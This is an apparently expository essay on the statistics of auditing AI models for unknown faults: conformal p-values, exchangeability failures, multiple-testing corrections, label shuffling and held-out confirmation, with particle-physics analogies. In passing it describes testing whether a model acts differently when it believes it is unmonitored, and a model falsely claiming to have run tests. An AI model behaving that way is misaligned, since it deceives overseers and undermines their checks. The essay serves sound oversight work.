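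Even real monitors with nearly the same AUROC could flag very different amounts of text. Two monitors on Apertus had AUROCs of 0.9994 and 0.9991. At the 5% threshold, the first flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the repetition began, and the second flagged 52%. The second also flagged far more of the earlier text.

The thresholds worked as intended on new prompts from the same sources, where between 4.5% and 5.6% of healthy responses raised an alarm. On prompts from two other sources, a programming contest and a set of medical questions, fewer than 1% did. The thresholds were therefore stricter than planned on those prompts, and some of the monitors gave early warning much less often there.

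### An excess of 46 sigma from nothing

The change of prompts made those monitors too quiet, but a failure of exchangeability can just as easily produce false alarms.

Araz and Spannowsky's example comes from the search for new particles. A new particle would show up as an excess of collisions near one mass, on top of a smooth background of ordinary collisions. Physicists choose a range of masses where the particle might be, called the signal region. They use collisions at neighbouring masses, called sidebands, as reference data to learn what the background looks like.

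They used the LHC Olympics data, a public set of simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions with the true origin of each collision known. They trained a classifier to distinguish the signal region from the sidebands using four features of each collision, and used its output as the anomaly score. They did not give it the mass, but the features were correlated with the mass, so background collisions looked slightly different in the signal region. The background collisions had an average score of 0.292 there and 0.283 in the sidebands.

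Because of this small difference, 8.7% of background collisions in the signal region reached a threshold that 5% should have reached. Araz and Spannowsky report that the mismatch, taken at face value, produces an excess of about 46 sigma from background alone.

A 5% flag rate on 60,000 background collisions would give 3,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 53 if the collisions are independent. The actual rate of 8.7% gives 5,220 flags, about 42 standard deviations too many. With four times as many collisions, the excess would be about 83 standard deviations, so a larger audit makes the false result look more certain. More reference data didn't lower the rate, which stayed near 8.7% with either 100 or 380,000 sideband collisions.

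They chose this kind of classifier as a stress test because it looks for any difference between the two regions. An AI auditor does the same thing by training a classifier to distinguish an old model's transcripts from a new model's.

Conformal p-values allow a check on exchangeability. If it holds, the p-values of normal cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so too many small ones among audited cases known to be normal show that it does not hold. In the simulation, labels identified the normal cases, but an auditor of a new AI model would have to read transcripts to decide which cases are normal.

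Exchangeability can also fail when neither the model nor the prompts have changed. Suppose 1,000 reference transcripts come in pairs from 500 scenarios, and the two transcripts in each pair always have the same score. A new transcript from a fresh scenario has a 1 in 501 chance of scoring above all of them, but its p-value will be 1/1001. The true false positive rate at that threshold is about twice what the auditor believes.

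### Weights and groups

The reference data often have a different mix of cases from the audited data. Suppose the reference set contains 900 ordinary chats and 100 coding sessions, the audited set is half chats and half coding sessions, and coding sessions tend to have higher scores. A threshold based on the reference data will then produce too many false flags.

A weighted conformal p-value corrects for this by giving each reference case a weight w, which is how much more common that kind of case is among normal audited cases than in the reference data. The formula becomes

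p = (w(new case) + total weight of reference cases scoring at or above s) / (w(new case) + total weight of all reference cases).

In the example, a chat gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and a coding session gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose two reference chats and three reference coding sessions score at least as high as a new coding session. The new session's ordinary p-value is 6/1001, about 0.006. Its weighted p-value is (5 + 1.1 + 15)/(5 + 500 + 500), about 0.021.

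The rank argument works again with the correct weights, which the auditor usually has to estimate, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish reference cases from audited ones. When Araz and Spannowsky did this, the false positive rate in the signal region fell from 8.7% back to 5.0%, and the 46-sigma excess disappeared.

The correction also made real signals harder to find. When they added enough collisions from a real new particle to make up 1% of the signal region, weighting raised the median p-value of those collisions from 0.049 to 0.087.

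Araz and Spannowsky learned their weights from the anomaly scores, which creates a deeper problem for an auditor who wants to count flags. If a classifier learned such weights perfectly, the weighted reference scores would have the same distribution as the audited scores, including those of any faulty cases. About 5% of audited cases would then reach a 5% threshold no matter what was wrong with them. A few faulty cases might still rank near the top, but the number of flags could never look excessive. In the simulation, the labels prove that the 46-sigma excess was false. A real audit has no such labels, so the disappearance of an excess after this kind of weighting would be little evidence that it was false.

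An AI auditor can avoid much of this by learning the weights only from the prompts' topic, language and length. A fault in the model can't change a prompt that the auditor wrote beforehand, although it can change what users write later in a long session. If the auditor can run both models, it is simpler to give them the same prompts and not use weights.

Even correct weights control the false positive rate only on average over the audited mix. To control it within each kind of case, the auditor can calibrate each group separately (Mondrian calibration). The auditor then compares the new coding session only with the 100 reference coding sessions, which gives a p-value of 4/101, about 0.040.

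Araz and Spannowsky use made-up data in six groups to show why each group needs its own threshold. A single threshold had the right false positive rate overall, but the average p-value of normal cases was 0.66 in the group with the lowest scores and 0.33 in the group with the highest, when it should have been 0.5 in both. The auditor has to fix the groups before seeing the scores, because drawing groups around an apparent excess would invalidate the p-values. Smaller groups also raise the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.01 when 1,000 reference transcripts are divided into ten equal groups.

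Some odd cases don't fit into a few fixed groups. An agent that reads a password file may be behaving normally during system administration but not while writing a poem. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by giving more weight to reference cases whose circumstances resemble the new one's. This reduces the effective number of reference cases, so the method also uses the other audited cases, adjusting for the possibility that some are abnormal. It then ranks the resulting local scores against those of the reference cases to get a valid p-value. The p-value's validity still depends on the reference data being exchangeable with the normal audited cases.

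A single threshold can also make a detector miss almost everything. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods across three model families and eleven languages. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in a model's text so that a detector can recognise the text later. The researchers set their thresholds from unwatermarked text.

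These are their two worst results for models that simply continue a text, averaged over languages.

| Watermark and model | AUROC | Detected with one shared threshold | Detected with a threshold per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram on Gemma | 0.986 | 0% | 80% |
| XSIR on Qwen | 0.978 | 22% | 79% |

The AUROCs show that the watermarks were present and that the scores separated marked from unmarked text well. But the shared threshold was so high that hardly any marked text reached it. For XSIR on Qwen, 82% of marked text reached the threshold in Hindi and 17% in English.

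In models trained to follow instructions, detection was worse for most combinations, and setting separate thresholds by language often made little difference. For the KGW watermark on Gemma, they raised the detection rate only from 39% to 41%.

### Choosing the reference data for a new model

If the reference data for a new AI model are transcripts from its predecessor, exchangeability fails even when both models get the same prompts, because developers build the new model to be different. These transcripts are still the obvious choice, since developers have plenty of them and people have had time to find the old model's faults.

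Suppose the new model gives slightly longer and more technical answers, which harmlessly raises every anomaly score by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.48% of the new transcripts will reach a threshold that only 0.1% of the old ones reached. The auditor should expect nearly ten false flags in 2,000 transcripts. If the audit raises an alarm at six or more flags, it will raise a false alarm about 92% of the time.

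Weights can't fix this, because they correct for a different mix of prompts, and here the prompts are the same but the behaviour has changed. Flags against a predecessor are best treated as a list of differences for people to read. The threshold then controls how much they have to read, and its nominal false positive rate no longer applies to harmless changes.

A reference model more closely related to the new model gives fewer false alarms because the two differ less. An auditor with access to the developer's files could use a version of the new model saved before the last stage of training, but both versions would contain any fault from the earlier stages.

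The reference data that most closely match the audited transcripts come from the new model itself. The auditor can draw transcripts at random from the same sessions, set some aside as reference data and audit the rest. Random selection makes the two parts exchangeable, but it also spreads every fault evenly between them. The p-values are therefore valid however many faults the model has, and the number of flags is no evidence of whether it has any. A comparison within one model is more useful if the reference data come from particular conditions, such as one language or one kind of task. It can then reveal a fault that is absent from those conditions, but it can also flag harmless differences between conditions.

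People could remove faults from the new model's own transcripts by reading them and keeping only the good ones. This is slow, and it can accidentally lower the threshold. If the readers throw out the most unusual 1% of transcripts to be safe, and most of those were harmless, about 1% of normal transcripts in the audit will score above the entire reference set. The false positive rate would then be about ten times the intended 0.1%.

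Leaving some faulty transcripts in the reference data has the opposite effect, at least if they have high scores. They push the threshold up, so false flags become rarer. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination reduced the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 0.9%. If the faulty transcripts score low instead, false flags become more common, but only a little. Should a fifth of the reference transcripts be faulty and all of them score low, a 0.1% false positive rate would rise to about 0.125%. (These results apply when the contamination affects only the threshold. If it also affects the data used to build the score, the score itself can change, as it did in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' experiments.)

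Contamination reduces power far more. If the auditor flags only the top 0.1%, and one in 500 reference transcripts from the predecessor has a fault with very high scores, the threshold will fall among the scores of those faulty transcripts. Most of the successor's transcripts with the same fault could then go unflagged.

In principle, the auditor could account for harmless change by comparing releases instead of transcripts. The auditor would measure how much each earlier release that turned out to be sound differed from the model before it, then check whether the newest release differs from its predecessor by an unusual amount. The conformal formula applies with n as the number of these earlier releases. With ten, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 requires 19. Even then, the releases would have to be exchangeable, which is doubtful when training methods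 and the size of improvements keep changing.

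## Correcting for the number of places searched

An auditor with 2,000 conformal p-values will look at the lowest one first. It is low partly because it is the lowest of 2,000, so the auditor has to correct for the number of p-values searched.

Physicists use two p-values when a search covers many places. The local p-value is calculated at the place where the search found its largest excess, as if the analyst had chosen that place in advance. The global p-value is the probability of finding an excess at least that extreme anywhere in the search if nothing is wrong. The difference between them is the look-elsewhere effect, and the global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor.

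Suppose the lowest of the 2,000 p-values is 0.0001. If the p-values are independent and there is no failure to find, the chance that at least one is this low is 1 − 0.9999^2000 ≈ 0.18, or nearly one audit in five. The trial factor, which is this chance divided by the lowest p-value, is about 1,800.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a treatment with no overall effect can seem to work in some subgroup of patients. A place-unknown audit has a very similar problem, with groups of prompts instead of groups of patients.

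### Bonferroni: limiting the chance of any false alarm

The Bonferroni rule divides the allowed chance of a false alarm equally among the tests. An auditor who runs N tests and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm flags a result only if its p-value is at most 0.05/N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, and N × 0.05/N is 0.05. The rule therefore keeps the familywise error rate (the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole search) at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

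With 2,000 transcripts and one score, the rule flags a transcript only if its p-value is at most 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. A conformal p-value cannot be below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference transcripts, so the auditor needs at least 39,999 reference transcripts before the rule can flag anything. With 50 scores there are 100,000 tests, so the limit falls to 0.0000005 and the auditor needs at least 1,999,999 reference transcripts.

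With one score, the rule is only slightly stricter than it needs to be. An auditor with 39,999 reference transcripts and 2,000 new ones flags only the new transcripts that score above every reference transcript. If nothing is wrong, the highest of all 41,999 scores belongs to a new transcript 4.8% of the time, which is close to the 5% allowed.

With 50 scores, the Bonferroni correction can lose a lot of power unnecessarily. In the extreme case, all 50 are the same score under different names, and the chance of a false alarm is only about 0.1%. In the earlier example of a fault that raises a score by four standard deviations, a threshold of 0.1% caught 82% of the faulty transcripts. The Bonferroni threshold for one score would catch 48%, and the threshold for 50 scores would catch only 19%.

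### Benjamini-Hochberg: limiting the share of false alarms

Many auditors can accept a few false alarms as long as most flags are real, and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule is designed for them. The auditor chooses a level q and then does the following.

1. Sort the N p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N.
3. Flag the k transcripts with the lowest p-values.

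With q at 10% and 2,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.00005 for the lowest p-value, 0.0001 for the next, and 0.0005 for the tenth. If the auditor has 1,999 reference transcripts and ten new transcripts score above all of them, each of the ten has a p-value of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, so the rule flags all ten. If only nine scored that high and the rest looked ordinary, the rule would flag none, because the limit for the ninth is 0.00045. The rule works well for a fault that shows up in many transcripts. To flag a single terrible transcript, the auditor would need 19,999 reference transcripts.

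The rule keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false alarms, at or below q. The share counts as zero if there are no flags. If the model has no faults, every flag is false, so the share is 100% whenever anything is flagged, and the chance of any flag is at most q. If the model has some real faults, the chance of at least one false alarm can be much higher than q.

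Grosso and colleagues simulated a search through 50 separate classes of collision, ten of which contained a real signal. These are the averages over 3,000 simulations, with each rule set to 5%.

| Rule | At least one false alarm | Average share of false alarms | Real signals found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 20% | 7.0 |
| Bonferroni | 4% | 1% | 3.4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22% | 4% | 4.9 |

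They recommend limiting the false discovery rate when a search only produces leads for later study, and the familywise error rate when it supports a claim of discovery. Auditors would then use Benjamini-Hochberg to decide which transcripts people read, and something like Bonferroni before announcing that a model is faulty.

A false discovery rate of 10% means that the share of flags that are false averages 10% over many audits, counting an audit with no flags as zero. The share in a single audit can be much higher. A method that flags nothing in nine audits out of ten, and only normal transcripts in the tenth, has a false discovery rate of 10%. In a made-up search by Araz and Spannowsky with 200 regions and q at 10%, the rule flagged all ten real signals and two false ones, so 17% of the flags were false.

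Song, Jin and Candès (2026) add in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the guarantee fails if the auditor changes q after looking, for instance from 5% to 10% because 5% gave too few flags. They offer an upper limit on the actual share of false alarms that holds at every threshold at once with, say, 90% confidence. If nothing is wrong and the scores are exchangeable, the ranks of new transcripts among reference transcripts behave exactly like the ranks of random numbers. The auditor can therefore simulate the ranks and find a curve that the number of false flags stays under, at all thresholds, in 90% of simulations. If the curve allows six false flags at a threshold where the auditor has 20 flags, then at most 30% of those flags are false, with 90% confidence.

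The p-values in an audit all depend on the same reference transcripts, so they aren't independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still works for ordinary conformal p-values. Nobody has shown this for the weighted and grouped versions, for which Araz and Spannowsky recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. This correction divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 8.2 for 2,000 transcripts. Flagging ten transcripts in the example would then require about 16,400 reference transcripts instead of 1,999.

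### Repeating the whole search on data without a signal

When many looks overlap, physicists usually prefer to measure the look-elsewhere effect directly. They simulate data with no new particle in it many times, run the entire search on each simulated dataset and record the largest excess. The global p-value is the share of simulations whose largest excess was at least as big as the largest one in the real data. The overlap between looks needs no separate correction, because the simulated searches overlap in the same way.

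The physicist Luis Alvarez described an early version in his 1968 Nobel lecture. A program called GAME mixed an experimenter's real histogram with a hundred simulated ones that had no particle in them. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. In that case, the experimenter searched by eye. If an audit relies on a human or a model to read transcripts and pick out the strange ones, repeating the search faithfully means repeating that reading too.

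An auditor who can treat an older model as sound can repeat the whole audit on it. The auditor runs the same prompts through the old model 19 times to get 19 batches of 2,000 transcripts, applies all 50 scores to each batch, puts the scores on a common scale using separate data, and records the most extreme score in each batch. If the new model's most extreme score is more extreme than all 19, the global p-value is 1/20, or 5%. This takes 38,000 reference transcripts, whereas Bonferroni takes almost two million. The method also works when several sessions come from the same scenario, because every batch contains the same scenarios. However, the result applies only to the audit as a whole, so the auditor doesn't get a list of faulty transcripts with a controlled error rate.

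Physicists need far more repetitions, because estimating a p-value at the five-sigma level takes about ten million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a shortcut for searches along a continuous scale, such as particle mass.

At each mass m, the analyst calculates a number q(m), which measures how much better the data fit with a particle of that mass than without one. The global p-value is the chance that the highest point of this curve exceeds some level c. For that to happen, the curve must either start above c or cross it on the way up. So

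P(max q > c) ≤ P(χ²₁ > c) + N(c),

where N(c) is the expected number of upward crossings, and χ²₁ is the square of a bell-curve variable with standard deviation 1, which is how q behaves at a single mass if there is no particle. A high level is crossed so rarely that counting the crossings would take millions of simulations. But the statistician Robert Davies had already worked out how fast the number falls as the level rises:

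N(c) = N(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

The analyst can therefore count crossings at a low level c₀ in a few simulations and use that count to calculate the expected number at higher levels. Gross and Vitells ran 100 simulations of a made-up search and found an average of 4.34 upcrossings at a level of 0.5. For a local excess of five sigma, c is 25, and N(25) is 4.34 × e^(−12.25), or about 0.00002. The local p-value is 0.00000057 (twice the usual figure for five sigma, because this test also counts deficits), so the trial factor is about 37. They checked the formula against about a million simulations and found it very accurate for large excesses.

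For a local excess of Z sigma, they also give the approximation

trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × 𝒩 × Z,

where 𝒩 is the effective number of independent search regions. In their example it is 5.58, which gives a factor of 36 at five sigma. The factor is much larger than 5.58 because the search also picks the best position within each region, and this matters more for larger excesses.

The best-known application is the search for the Higgs boson. ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered it, searched masses from 110 to 600 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses). It reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1 sigma, which corresponds to a trial factor of about 100. The other experiment, CMS, used a range of 110 to 145 GeV and had a trial factor of about 12.

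An AI auditor can rarely use this formula. It needs a statistic whose behaviour at each point is known and a smooth scale, such as position in a long transcript or the number of training steps, whereas prompts and judges have no natural order. But the principle that overlapping tests should need less correction still applies. When Grosso and colleagues increased the number of points in a simulated scan from 100 to 350, the Bonferroni factor rose from 100 to 350, while the true trial factor rose only from about 48 to 50. Likewise, adding a 51st score that nearly duplicates the 50th should barely increase the correction an auditor needs.

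The simpler Bonferroni correction sometimes does better than the Gross-Vitells correction. *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect* (Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues, 2016) shows that Gross-Vitells can be stricter than Bonferroni when there are few tests. This seems to have happened in an example from Araz and Spannowsky, who scanned 60 windows and found a local p-value of about 0.0005. The Gross-Vitells formula turned this into a global p-value of about 0.06, while Bonferroni gives 60 × 0.0005 = 0.03. Bonferroni can't understate a global p-value if the local one is right, so either the formula gave too high a value or the local p-value was too low.

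### What counts as elsewhere

All these corrections depend on what "anywhere in the search" includes, which isn't obvious even for one scan. An earlier collider had ruled out a Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence, so ATLAS could have argued that those masses no longer counted. Grosso and colleagues think they should count, because physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. The same test works for an audit. If last year's audit found no problems on medical prompts, those prompts still belong to this year's search if the auditor would report a problem found on them.

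Grosso and colleagues describe three levels of "elsewhere", which translate to AI audits roughly as follows.

| Level | In particle physics | In an AI audit | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | All masses in one distribution | All prompts or transcripts, with one score | The person running that score |
| Several analyses | All types of collision and all distributions in a programme of searches | All scores, layers, judges and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | The head of the audit |
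| Everything | All searches at a laboratory | All audits by a developer or for a regulator | The developer's management or the regulator |

Physicists have handled the middle level on a large scale. CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron, an American collider, divided its collisions into 399 types and scanned 5,036 distributions for anything unexpected. ATLAS sorted collisions into 704 classes, kept 686 for the statistical analysis and scanned two distributions in each. These general searches are the closest physics comes to an audit for unspecified failures. To get a global p-value, the physicists simulated collisions without new particles and ran the full search on them, across all the classes at once.

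The number of looks also rises quickly in an audit. The 50 scores in the running example could come from five detectors at eight layers each, plus ten questions to a judge. Applying them to four checkpoints makes 400,000 tests, for which Bonferroni needs 7,999,999 reference transcripts. Searching over groups of inputs can add even more looks. If an auditor defines groups by 20 yes/no properties, such as whether a prompt is long, and each property can be present, absent or ignored, there are about 3.5 billion possible groups. Most of them overlap heavily, so Bonferroni would be far too strict, but making no correction would be far too lax.

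Nobody in physics formally corrects for the number of searches across the whole field. The five-sigma convention is supposed to leave enough margin. The convention goes back to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field looked at 100,000 or more potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years.

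Few AI auditors have enough reference transcripts for that margin. A regulator that receives 40 audits of sound models a year, each with a familywise error rate of 5%, should expect two false alarms a year. It can allow for this only if it knows how many audits were done and what each one corrected for. Grosso and colleagues recommend that analysts state what they scanned and why alongside every global p-value, and auditors could easily do the same.

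### Detectors that search while they learn

So far the auditor could at least list the places searched. With a detector that learns from the audited data, there is no list.

Suppose a program turns each transcript into 500 numbers, and the auditor has 2,000 transcripts from an old model and 2,000 from a new one. Suppose also that the two models behave identically and that the numbers vary independently. The auditor trains a simple classifier, which finds the weighted sum of the 500 numbers that best separates the new transcripts from the old ones. If zᵢ is the difference between the two averages of the i-th number, measured in standard errors, the difference along this best direction is

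√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₅₀₀²).

When nothing is wrong, each zᵢ² averages 1, so the 500 squares sum to about 500, and the z-score along the direction of largest difference is about √500, or 22. An auditor who tested this direction as if it had been chosen in advance would report a 22-sigma difference between two identical models.

Training the classifier in effect searches every direction and keeps the one with the largest difference. There are infinitely many directions, so a Bonferroni correction doesn't work. For this simple classifier, theory gives the right comparison. By chance, 22 is typical and 25 would occur only about once in 9,000 audits. There is usually no such theory for a neural network, because the range of differences it can detect depends on its design and how long it trains.

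*Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025) compares neural-network anomaly detectors with a much simpler search, which divides the data into bins and picks the one with the largest discrepancy. Testing that bin on the same data gives a p-value that is too low, because it treats the lowest local p-value as a global one. Neural networks use a different selection method, but the effect on p-values is fundamentally the same.

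A detector fixed before the audit doesn't have this problem, because it wasn't adjusted to the audited transcripts. Examples are a Mahalanobis distance fitted only to reference data and a judge whose prompt was written beforehand. The problem returns if the auditor picks the layer with the most flags or rewrites the judge's prompt after reading some of the transcripts. An AI agent that reads all 2,000 transcripts and reports the most suspicious pattern also searches implicitly, since nobody can list the patterns it might have reported.

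Full recalibration repeats everything, including the training, on many datasets in which nothing is wrong. Grosso and colleagues call this the gold standard. It gives correct p-values however flexible the detector is, and it uses all the data for both training and testing. Splitting the data, the subject of the next section, also gives correct p-values but leaves less data for each. However, full recalibration at five sigma would take about ten million rounds of retraining, which is impractical for a large network. An audit can use far fewer. Reaching a p-value of 5% takes 19 rounds, and reaching 0.1% takes 999, which is about six weeks on one machine if each round takes an hour.

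The auditor can use these rounds for several detectors at once by running all of them on each dataset and recording the most extreme result. This accounts for the overlap between detectors without a Bonferroni correction.

Regularisation makes the detector less flexible, for example by limiting the size of its weights, allowing only a few active features or stopping training early. This reduces the number of chance patterns it finds. In the example above, a classifier restricted to five of the 500 numbers would find a chance difference of about √5, or 2.2, standard errors instead of 22. The smaller difference still doesn't give a valid p-value, so regularisation doesn't replace recalibration.

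Restricting the classifier to a few numbers can greatly increase its power if the auditor chooses the right ones. Suppose that a real fault shifts the averages by five standard errors in one direction, and that the auditor calibrates each classifier to a 5% false alarm rate. A classifier that uses 500 numbers detects the fault about 20% of the time. One restricted to five numbers detects it about 98% of the time if the fault affects only those five, but only 5% of the time, its false alarm rate, if the fault affects none of them. An auditor who doesn't know what the fault looks like can't tell which case applies. Grosso and colleagues make the same point about searches for new particles, where the best amount of regularisation depends on the unknown signal.

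### No simulation of a sound model

Recalibration needs data in which nothing is wrong. Physicists have a well-tested theory of ordinary collisions, so they can simulate collisions without the new particle, but even these simulations can be inaccurate. In a simple counting example by Araz and Spannowsky, underestimating the background by 10% produced a false excess in about 25% of windows, when the rate should have been 5%.

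Nothing comparable exists for AI models. Nobody has a theory of how a sound language model would answer 2,000 prompts, and nobody can build a model known to have no failures and use its answers instead. Auditors usually substitute an older model with a good record, as in the 19 repeated batches above. Even a perfect look-elsewhere correction then can't prevent alarms about harmless differences in style between the two models. Resampling the new model's own transcripts (the bootstrap) doesn't help either, because it counts any fault in them as normal.

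In some audits, the auditor can get suitable data by shuffling labels. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is monitoring it, without saying what the difference might be. The auditor runs each of 1,000 scenarios twice, once with a note that the session is monitored and once with a note that it isn't, and trains a detector to distinguish the two sets of runs. Then the auditor swaps the two labels in randomly chosen scenarios, retrains the detector and records how well it does. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles in which the detector did at least as well as with the real labels) / 1,000.

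If the note makes no difference to the model, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the p-value is exact. This works for any detector and any number of scores, as long as the auditor repeats the whole search after each shuffle. The detector also must not use the note itself, or it will always separate the two sets perfectly.

Shuffling requires that the labels be exchangeable when nothing is wrong. They are exchangeable in the monitoring example because the auditor controls the only difference between the two runs. If the monitored sessions came from one group of users and the unmonitored sessions from another, the detector could succeed by picking up differences between the users. Shuffling the labels "old model" and "new model" is a valid test of whether the models differ at all, but developers already know that they do.

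Shuffling also suits place-unknown audits. Suppose a model gets 200 of 2,000 questions wrong, and the questions fall into 40 topics of 50 each. The worst topic has 11 wrong answers, more than twice the average of five, which gives it a local p-value of about 0.009. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the right and wrong marks among all 2,000 questions and records the number of wrong answers in the worst topic each time. At least one topic has 11 or more wrong answers in roughly 30% of shuffles, so the global p-value is about 0.3 and the result is not unusual. The test only shows whether errors are concentrated in certain topics, so a model that got 40% of the questions wrong in every topic would pass.

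## Searching on one part of the data and confirming on another

An auditor can also avoid having to correct for the search by dividing the transcripts at random into two parts. The auditor searches the first part by any method, writes down exactly what turned up, and tests that finding once on the second part, the held-out data. Grosso and colleagues call this the oldest and simplest solution to the problem of testing an idea on the data that suggested it.

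The auditor fixes the candidate and its test at the end of the search, before looking at the held-out data, so that data can't have influenced either. A 5% test therefore has at most a 5% chance of confirming a candidate that is only a coincidence. This holds for every candidate the search could have produced, so the number of places the auditor searched doesn't matter, even if nobody could count them. An auditor who tests three candidates on the held-out data has to correct only for those three tests.

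For example, the classifier in the previous section found a difference of 22 standard errors between two identical models by searching every direction in a space of 500 numbers. On held-out transcripts, the difference along that direction would be due to chance alone and would exceed two standard errors only about 2.3% of the time.

When an audit looks for failures of an unknown kind, splitting the data also lets auditors name a failure before they test for it. Suppose a reader of the first 1,000 transcripts notices that the model sometimes claims to have run tests it never ran. The reader defines this fault in writing, and someone then counts how often it occurs in the held-out transcripts and in reference transcripts.

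The two parts have to be independent. If sessions from the same scenario tend to behave alike and appear in both parts, coincidences from the search will recur in the held-out data. The auditor should therefore assign each scenario entirely to one part.

Splitting the data also protects only against chance. Araz and Spannowsky's false excess came from a mismatch between the reference data and the audited data, which would be present in both parts. By the earlier calculation, the excess was about 42 standard deviations on all the data, so it would still be about 30 on half of it.

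### What the split costs

Splitting the data makes a fault harder to detect because each test has less data. Suppose a fault is large enough that a two-sided 5% test on all the data would detect it 80% of the time. On half the data, the same test would detect it only 51% of the time, even if the search picked the right candidate.

The search may also pick a poor candidate, because it has less data too. In the previous section's example of a real fault, splitting the data in half reduces the power of the classifier with 500 numbers from about 20% to about 14%, and the power of the classifier restricted to the right five numbers from 98% to about 90%.

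One compromise is k-folding. The auditor divides the data into k parts, trains a detector on all but one part, uses it to score the remaining part, and repeats until every part has a score. No detector scores a transcript it was trained on, and the final test uses all the data. But the detectors share most of their training data, so the p-values are slightly biased and need a further correction. Grosso and colleagues note that nobody has established how reliable this correction is at high significance.

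### A worked case: JANUS

JANUS is Repantis and colleagues' method for searching through a fixed list of yes/no properties. The auditor divides the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set. For each of the L properties, the auditor calculates the lift, which is the error rate on questions with the property minus the error rate on questions without it.

To find out how large a lift can arise by chance, the auditor makes K decoys. Each decoy is a copy of a randomly chosen property with its yes/no labels shuffled among the discovery questions, so the group sizes stay the same but any link with the errors disappears. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties with a lift of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys. The estimated false discovery proportion is

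(L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

The numerator estimates how many real properties would pass by chance, and dividing it by the number that did pass gives the estimated share of passes due to chance. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 0.10. For instance, with ten properties and 200 decoys, a threshold that six properties pass is acceptable if no more than 12 decoys pass it.

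The properties that pass go on to the held-out set. JANUS confirms a property if the same group still has the higher error rate, the difference is at least ten percentage points, and both groups contain enough questions. The auditor chooses the ten-point minimum before looking at the held-out errors.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions they had built. To answer each one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. It got 102 right. With 80 questions in each set, JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties.

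| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Difference, discovery | Difference, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups from project to code, instead of one | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Three lookups and an indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, an indirect question and confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups and confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
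| Three lookups and flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five all reflect the same pattern: the model does badly when it has to follow a long chain of lookups. In several errors it stopped partway and returned an intermediate key. The researchers had built in this difficulty on purpose, so the result shows that the method can recover a very large effect, not that it can discover an unknown one.

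They also tried two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents. On MuSiQue, the model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly, and none of the seven properties passed the discovery stage. On LongBench v2, it answered 56 of 115 correctly, and none of the 41 properties passed. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates but has no such check, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

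A separate run on LongBench v2, with a different split and 34 properties, shows why the held-out set is useful. Twenty properties had a difference of at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one of them, a high density of names and similar phrases, exceeded a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the decoys. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the other questions. The difference was only 5 points on the held-out questions, so JANUS did not confirm it.

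### False confirmations

Repantis and colleagues measured how often their method confirms a pattern when there is none. They shuffled the errors among the questions in each set and repeated the audit, 50,000 times in all. For comparison, they also selected properties using exact permutation p-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, then applied the same held-out check.

| Audit | Benjamini-Hochberg: any selected | Any confirmed | JANUS: any selected | Any confirmed |
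|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, mainly because it had few decoys relative to the number of properties. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy above the threshold counts as 0.41 expected false findings. If four or fewer properties pass, even one such decoy puts the result over the limit, so the threshold has to be higher than every decoy. But a property can exceed all 100 decoys by chance. If all 141 differences were independent draws from one distribution, the largest would belong to a property rather than a decoy 29% of the time. In a paired experiment, using 1,000 decoys reduced the chance of a false confirmation from 8.4% to 3.7%.

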